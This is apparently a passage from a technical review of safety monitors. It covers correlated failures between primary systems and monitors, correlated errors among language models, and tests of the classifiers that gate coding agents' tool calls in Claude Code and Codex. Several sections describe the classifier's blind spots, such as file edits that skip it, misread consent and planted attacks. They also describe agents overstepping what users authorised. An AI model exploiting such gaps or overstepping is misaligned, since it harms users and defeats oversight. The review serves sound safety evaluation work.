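| Ordinary | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 252 |

Multiplying the two overall rates predicts about 10 joint failures per million situations, but the actual number is about 25 times higher. Although the monitor looks 99% reliable, it misses a quarter of the primary system's errors because half of those errors happen in the hard situations.

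Both miss rates are correct. A tester who plants dangerous actions in randomly chosen situations will measure 1%, and a tester who collects the primary system's own errors will measure 25%. The 25% already includes the covariance, so it is the right figure to multiply by the primary system's error rate. Anthropic's 17% is the same kind of figure because it comes from dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions. That rate may no longer hold for a new agent that makes different mistakes.

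Improving the primary system may help less than expected. Eliminating its errors in ordinary situations would halve its total errors but only reduce joint failures from 252 to 250 per million. Halving the monitor's miss rate in hard situations would nearly halve joint failures, even though the monitor's overall miss rate would only fall from 1% to about 0.75%.

A monitor that misses more dangers on average can also be the better choice. One that missed 10% of dangers in every situation would let through about 100 errors per million, fewer than half as many as the monitor in the table. But *Modelling software design diversity* warns that a very different second program may be so unreliable that another program of the original kind would have worked better with the first.

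*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make individual programs more reliable while making their failures less diverse. If developers fix the primary system and the monitor using the same test cases, the errors that remain in both are likely to be in situations those test cases missed.

Experiments have measured how strongly some real systems' failures overlap. For a new pair, engineers can test the two systems together instead of estimating the covariance, but this takes many tests. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, to be 99% confident that a protection system fails in no more than one emergency in 10,000, engineers must run about 46,000 realistic test emergencies without a failure.

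### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a legitimate way to multiply two probabilities. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it could plausibly be called fault-free. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might have been able to argue that its design had no faults.

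The argument replaces the question of how often the simple system fails with the question of whether it can ever fail. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

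The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. The equality holds because whether B has a fault does not depend on which emergency occurs, so learning that B has a fault does not change the probability that today's emergency is hard for A. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

A monitor with a 99% chance of being perfect is much more useful than one that fails in 1% of emergencies. That 1% may be exactly the emergencies that defeat the primary system, and the first monitor has a 99% chance of handling all of those too.

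The assessors do not know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessors may begin to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number $C$, the probability of a fault common to both systems, and assume that such a fault always causes failure. Their bound becomes

$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

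Littlewood and Rushby consider $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$ plausible and conservative. These values give a risk of about 2 in 100,000. Making A ten times more reliable and B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect reduces the risk only to 1 in 100,000, because $C$ then accounts for nearly all of it.

They apply the same reasoning to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex one. The expected harm per hour is at most

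$$c_1(M_1 + F_A P_1) + c_2(M_2 + F_B P_2).$$

The first half covers misses. $F_A$ is the rate at which the primary system breaks a safety requirement, $P_1$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss such a violation, and $c_1$ is the cost of each miss. The second half covers false interventions. $P_2$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false interventions, $F_B$ is how often such a fault would cause them, and $c_2$ is the cost of each one. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the rates of misses and false interventions caused by parts that both systems share, such as sensors.

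A $P_1$ of $10^{-3}$ already greatly reduces the harm from misses. The requirement for false interventions is stricter, because the monitor can cause one without a rare error by the primary system. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that $P_2$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$ unless a false intervention does little harm or tests show that $F_B$ is small.

#### Perfect at the wrong task

A monitor can meet its specification and still do harm. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that the system carrying flight data was faulty. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

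A sign such as roll rate is a better indicator of a real fault in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore judge it by its reliability and do not apply the idea of perfection to it. The covariance problem arises here too, since the roll check was wrong during a stall, when an error was most dangerous.

Efforts to avoid false alarms can also create a shared failure. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers was still in charge, although it could not send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was probably there to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had better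 data. Working main computers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

#### Where the probability of perfection comes from

Proofs, reviews and tests without failures can support a claim that a monitor is perfect, but turning that evidence into a probability takes judgement. Littlewood and Rushby concede that no one has experience of assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating records of similar earlier systems, which helps only if the new system really is similar to them.

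The value of $C$ is also a judgement. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) addresses the problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two systems are not independent, and replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection". *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) also develops a more cautious treatment. Littlewood and Rushby summarise Littlewood and Povyakalo's work as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, they can be 85% confident that the two systems fail together less than once in 100 million emergencies. This holds however their beliefs about the two systems are linked, but it puts no limit on the failure rate in the remaining 15%.

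#### Tasks that are too hard for a simple monitor

The argument depends on the monitor being simple, which some tasks do not allow. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that computer vision has no simple alternative to neural networks. This makes it hard to check a learned vision system against fixed rules. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests allowing machine learning in a sensor but not in the "guards" that decide when to intervene, because it might make them impossible to verify. The guards could then be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense and still fail to react to a pedestrian the sensor missed.

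The argument doesn't help with a learned classifier that judges tool calls. As Littlewood and Rushby note, a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection. Anthropic's classifier has failed in tests, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is $p_A$, the agent's own error rate. The classifier still catches most dangerous actions in those tests, but only measurement can establish how much it helps.

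### How safety standards allow for common causes

Some regulators limit how much reliability anyone may claim for a system. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for any system, and that guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends a limit of $10^{-5}$ for common-cause faults. Such limits are crude, but they stop engineers from multiplying small probabilities together to claim that the risk is negligible.

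Other standards focus on keeping the monitor separate and developing it rigorously. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) describe how this would work for machine learning under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars. Engineers must find and remove any cause that could disable both the learned component and its monitor, and any way a failure in one could spread to the other. They can then treat the learned component as if safety did not depend on it, but they must develop the monitor to the safety level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines similarly allow a system to reach Level A, the most demanding level, with a main channel built only to Level C if the monitor is built to Level A.

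A search for common causes can find a shared sensor or power supply. It is less likely to find a situation that is hard for both systems, such as fog, because the situation is not a component of either system. Therefore, according to *Modelling software design diversity*, a claim that two systems' design faults are nearly uncorrelated needs positive evidence, even if the systems measure different physical quantities.

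## Experiments on whether two systems fail on the same cases

The simplest way to find out whether two systems fail together is to run both on the same inputs and count the inputs on which both fail. The best-known experiment of this kind used programs written by students.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. They called this N-version programming, and estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of that assumption.

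Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

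Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. In some pairs, one program failed on every input where the other did. For example, a program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed.

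Some students made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and test whether it is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180. The same mistake did not always cause failures on the same inputs, though. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the programs. As the covariance formula suggests, two systems can fail together because an input is hard, even if they get it wrong for different reasons.

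The published counts also show how well one of these programs would have monitored another. Suppose the monitor blocks any output that differs from its own. On average, it would fail on about 1.8% of the inputs on which the primary system fails. That is 26 times its usual failure rate, but it would still catch at least 98% of the primary system's failures. About half of its interventions would block correct outputs, because when two equally good programs disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong. Results would vary widely between pairs. The Irvine program that failed on all 323 inputs could have caught its Virginia partner's failures only where their wrong answers differed.

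### The dispute about N-version programming

Knight and Leveson recommended holding off on N-version programming in crucial systems until there was more evidence. They cautioned that their result came from a single application and small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They wrote that the result meant the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works.

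Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also found no sign that the latest UCLA experiment had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but unrelated faults can also cause failures on the same input. A NASA project that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested independence with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it.

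Knight and Leveson were right that separately written programs don't fail independently, but the figures in their reply also show that voting helped. The table gives these figures and those from a recent repeat of the experiment.

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 18 times |
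| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 times |
| Kelly's earlier experiment at UCLA | 27% | 20% | 1.4 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3 times |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting reduced failures from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. Had the programs failed independently, the figure would have been about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk about 40 times over, but would still have been better off with three programs than with one. The improvement varies too much between experiments to predict it for a new system. (Kelly's result may be unusually poor because his inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.)

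Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, and a vote among three programs cannot correct a mistake that two of them share.

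Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs. The quality of the programs mattered more. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs, so each was more reliable than the average group of three.

### A safer driver and a less effective monitor

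A monitor's miss rate can change even if nobody changes the monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this with a simulated car. The primary system was a single neural network that learned by trial and error to drive through a town. The monitor was a program with no machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of obstacles ahead using lidar, a laser scanner that the network did not use, and triggered emergency braking when the car got too close.

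Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training (C1 to C5) and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. They then replayed the trips with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Because the car behaved identically up to that point, the replay showed which crashes the monitor could prevent. However, it excluded any accidents that a false intervention earlier in the trip might cause on a real road.

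The network's crash rate fell between C1 and C5, from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre in the lightest traffic. With the monitor, however, the car was safest at C2 at every level of traffic.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Share of crashes prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
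| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2, but the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%. The car with both systems therefore crashed 18% more often.

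Terrosi and colleagues explain that the hazards left after training are increasingly of kinds that the monitor cannot handle. That explains why the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes, but it doesn't fully explain why the car became less safe. In the traffic with twice the vehicles, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while crashes that it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. The second rate could not have risen if training had only removed crashes, so C5 must also have got into some dangerous situations that C2 had avoided.

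The increase in crashes is less certain than the monitor's decline. Terrosi and colleagues give no error margins, and with 600 trips at each level of traffic, the 4% increase in the lightest traffic could easily be chance. The fall in the share of crashes prevented, from 76% to 57%, is too large to be chance. All five versions came from one training run, and even C5 crashed about every two to three and a half kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can happen, and do not say how common it is in real cars.

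The monitor had its own sensor and its own method of detecting obstacles, but neither prevented the problem. An engineer who measured the monitor with C2 and assumed it would work equally well with C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174. The remedy is to test the two systems together after every update to the primary system, which is a lot of work when that system is a neural network that changes often.

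### Language models that make the same mistakes

A language model that checks another may have learned from much of the same text. Measuring how much the two models' errors overlap is difficult because accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. However, even two models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more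 plausible than others.

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often, whoever had built them. A monitor from another company may therefore make somewhat different mistakes from the primary system, but the difference may be smaller if both models are accurate.

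Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often the two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every answer, and $c_{exp}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 82% of the questions (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If the two actually agree on 91%, then $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

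The trend towards similar mistakes may not hold for every kind of task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and found that the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. They also had groups of five programs vote on each output. Groups with programs from more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups with programs from a single model achieved 24%. But the single-model groups solved slightly more problems completely (94% against 91%), perhaps because more of them came from the best models.

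They also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Much of this difference may come from their measure, which increases with the number of tests. The average problem had about 21 edge-case tests and 10 ordinary ones.

#### A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. For each event, a model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

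The correlation of 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the same outcome is part of both errors. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Real models do better than random numbers, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them, but a correlation of 0.77 does not by itself show that the models share any mistaken belief.

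Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, partly because all the models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. The correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69 after a correction for this tendency and for a few extreme quantities. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.

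Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy did 6.6% better than teams that repeated a single one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. On this kind of task, running the same monitor several times would therefore not provide independent opinions, and adding weaker models would not replace a more accurate one.

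### From wrong answers to missed actions

Most of these experiments measure the answers models give, whereas a monitor has to judge what another system is about to do. A model that can't produce the right answer may still recognise a wrong one, so a monitor may catch the primary system's error even if it would have made the same error itself.

Kim and colleagues came closer to monitoring by using one model's answers to grade the others. The grader misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer, but it also rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

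In this setup, if the marker and the other model agree in only 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the marker still rejects the other model's wrong answer in the remaining 40%. A monitor that can only allow or block actions lacks this advantage, because every dangerous action it misjudges as safe goes ahead.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' actual accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

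If those scores are a fair guide to the written answers, the judge accepted at least half of the wrong answers from its own family and at least a third of Llama's. These figures are minimums and come from a pair that Goel and colleagues chose as an illustration. They suggest that a monitor could miss more errors from its own family than from others, but answering an exam question is very different from making a tool call. An agent may delete the wrong files because it misunderstood the user. A monitor that reads the same request might misunderstand it too, or might notice that the command goes beyond what the user asked. We cannot tell from exam scores which is more likely.

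A direct test would run agents from several developers on the same tasks and collect the dangerous actions they attempted. Monitors from each developer would then judge all of those actions. The monitors would have to be about equally good overall, since otherwise one could look better merely because it is more capable in general.

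## Tests of the classifier that blocks tool calls in Claude Code

Anthropic and several outside teams have tested auto mode's classifier on the actions of coding agents. Judging these actions is closer to a monitor's job than marking exam answers is. The teams report miss rates from about 6% to 81%. They used different kinds of dangerous action, and the classifier catches some kinds much more often than others.

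### What auto mode replaced

Claude Code's older default was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for these prompts in March 2026 had become 97% by August. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some requests. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with.)

Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar rule for any command beginning with "python". Such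 a rule allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

So for many users, the alternative to auto mode is no check. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for these users, but arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### Which calls reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three groups:

1. Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do commands that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as one that allows the project's tests. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the Python one.
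2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users can instead choose to send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds a delay.

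The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows a call, the call runs. If it flags the call, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding whether to block it. Most calls never need the slower second stage, which saves computation. Because the second stage sees only flagged calls, it cannot catch a dangerous call that the first stage allowed.

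Both stages apply more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping review on shared systems. A user can override most of these rules by asking for the exact action. "Force-push this branch" (overwrite the shared copy of a line of work) counts as consent to a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user says.

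Anthropic hides the agent's commentary and the tools' outputs from the classifier to protect it from persuasion and planted instructions. In tests, showing the classifier the commentary and outputs made it worse on a set of real dangerous actions. Hiding the user's messages too gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A separate program scans the tools' outputs for planted instructions and adds a warning to what the agent reads, but it does not block anything.

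When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. Everything the second agent does may then look authorised, even if the user never wanted it. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's actions when that agent finishes.

If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the call. After repeated refusals, it normally asks the user, but when running without a user, it ends the process.

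### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls. The first was 10,000 calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to send data to places it should not go.

| | Safe calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
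|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also causes most of the misses. The first stage had flagged 39 of the 57 invented leaks that got through, but the second stage released them. The proportion is similar for the overeager actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

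The 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52, for which a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The true number of dangerous actions getting through could therefore be half as large as the headline figure suggests, or nearly twice as large. (The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

Collecting more cases would narrow this interval but would not remove two possible biases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to help decide what to hide from the classifier, and classifiers usually do somewhat worse on new cases than on those used to improve them.

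### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on ambiguous requests in April 2026 (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one.

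In one prompt, a user says "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The system also contains jobs with similar names that belong to other people or other tickets. Ji and colleagues used fixed rules to determine which items each request covered, and counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything else. They ran Claude Code on every prompt in an isolated environment, and a language model compared each of the agent's 253 changes with the list of permitted items.

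| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The classifier did worse in the middle row than its miss rate suggests. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the safe ones, so overall its verdicts did not distinguish between them. It did somewhat better on job cancellations, where it blocked 15 of 30 unsafe actions and 6 of 17 safe ones. Service restarts account for 13 of the 22 mistaken blocks, and that number is inflated because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time.

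On systems in live use, the classifier blocked more unsafe actions and more safe ones. The overall miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%. A monitor should lower its threshold for blocking when more is at stake, but doing so doesn't make it better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

The labels contain some errors. A human reviewer disagreed with the language model's labels for 6 of 50 sampled actions. At that rate, about 30 labels in the full set would be disputed. Even if all 30 were for safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the overall miss rate would still be 76%.

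#### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The confidence intervals for the two figures are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from the file edits, which the classifier never received and so could not have caught. But the figures for the actions it did judge still differ, at 17% and 70%.

Differences between the test cases explain much of that gap. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, so the right answer often depended on who owned a job or branch. The agent could look this up, but the classifier does not receive the results of those searches. It can more easily recognise a risky kind of command, such as deleting many branches at once, than tell whether one ordinary-looking deletion has the wrong target. In Anthropic's cases, someone had noticed that the agent went too far, and many of these cases may have involved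 commands that looked dangerous in themselves.

The miss rate a particular user should expect depends on the user's mix of dangerous actions, not on either figure alone. If a tenth of those actions resembled the ones in Ji and colleagues' test and the rest resembled the ones in Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 22% of those it judged. If the split were even, it would miss about 44%.

Ambiguity also affects the agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. If the classifier also did worse when users left their limits unstated, it would tend to fail on the same tasks as the agent. Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses suggests that it does worse on such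 tasks, but Ji and colleagues found no clear trend in the miss rate as their requests became vaguer.

### File edits that skip the classifier

In Ji and colleagues' test environment, the lists of jobs and stored files were files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list directly. These edits accounted for 49 of the classifier's 78 misses in the file-deletion tasks. Nothing suggests the agent was trying to avoid the classifier, since editing the list was the easiest way left to complete the task.

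Anthropic relies on version control to make project edits reversible. That works for source code, because an edit to a program usually does nothing until someone runs it. It works less well if another system immediately reads the edited file and acts on it, for example by cancelling a job, before the user reviews the change.

Edits to some configuration files, such as one that describes a company's servers, may take effect only when the agent runs a command to apply them. The classifier judges that command, and Anthropic instructs it to also consider what the agent wrote to the file. Ji and colleagues' environment had no such second step, so their figures may overstate the danger for projects that have one. Project edits still skipped the classifier in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, the version tested in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

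### A comparison with 1,053 people

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

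The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

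Testers and auto mode missed the same 110 commands. If their misses were independent, they would be expected to share about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053). The overlap could not have been much larger, because auto mode missed only 116 commands. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed.

People like these testers would therefore add little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the sessions were independent, their misses would overlap this much by chance in only about one study in 200. However, Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, auto mode's 116 misses might come from one or two of them, and the evidence of overlap would be much weaker.

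The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because every command counted here was dangerous. It is not conclusive, since testers who reached 50 prompts may differ from those who did not.

The study does not show how people behave when their own work is at risk. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could destroy a year of work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

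Swapping in a clearly dangerous command also made the test easier than real sessions, where most of auto mode's misses occur because it reads an ambiguous request as consent. The swapped-in command did not come from such a request, so the classifier had less reason to assume consent. The 89% therefore cannot replace the 83% that auto mode caught in Anthropic's earlier test, let alone the 30% in Ji and colleagues' test. A reviewer who rejected every command would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study.

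#### Planted attacks

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on those attacks and on others Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

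That average includes attacks Anthropic had been able to study. On the unseen set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic does not say whether the stronger classifier blocked more safe actions, so some of the gain may come from a stricter threshold.

### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

Codex uses a different arrangement, which Trębacz and colleagues described in April 2026. Its main agent works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network connections it can reach. When an action would exceed those limits, a second agent called Auto-review decides whether to allow it. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The main agent found a safer way to continue after four of the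 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

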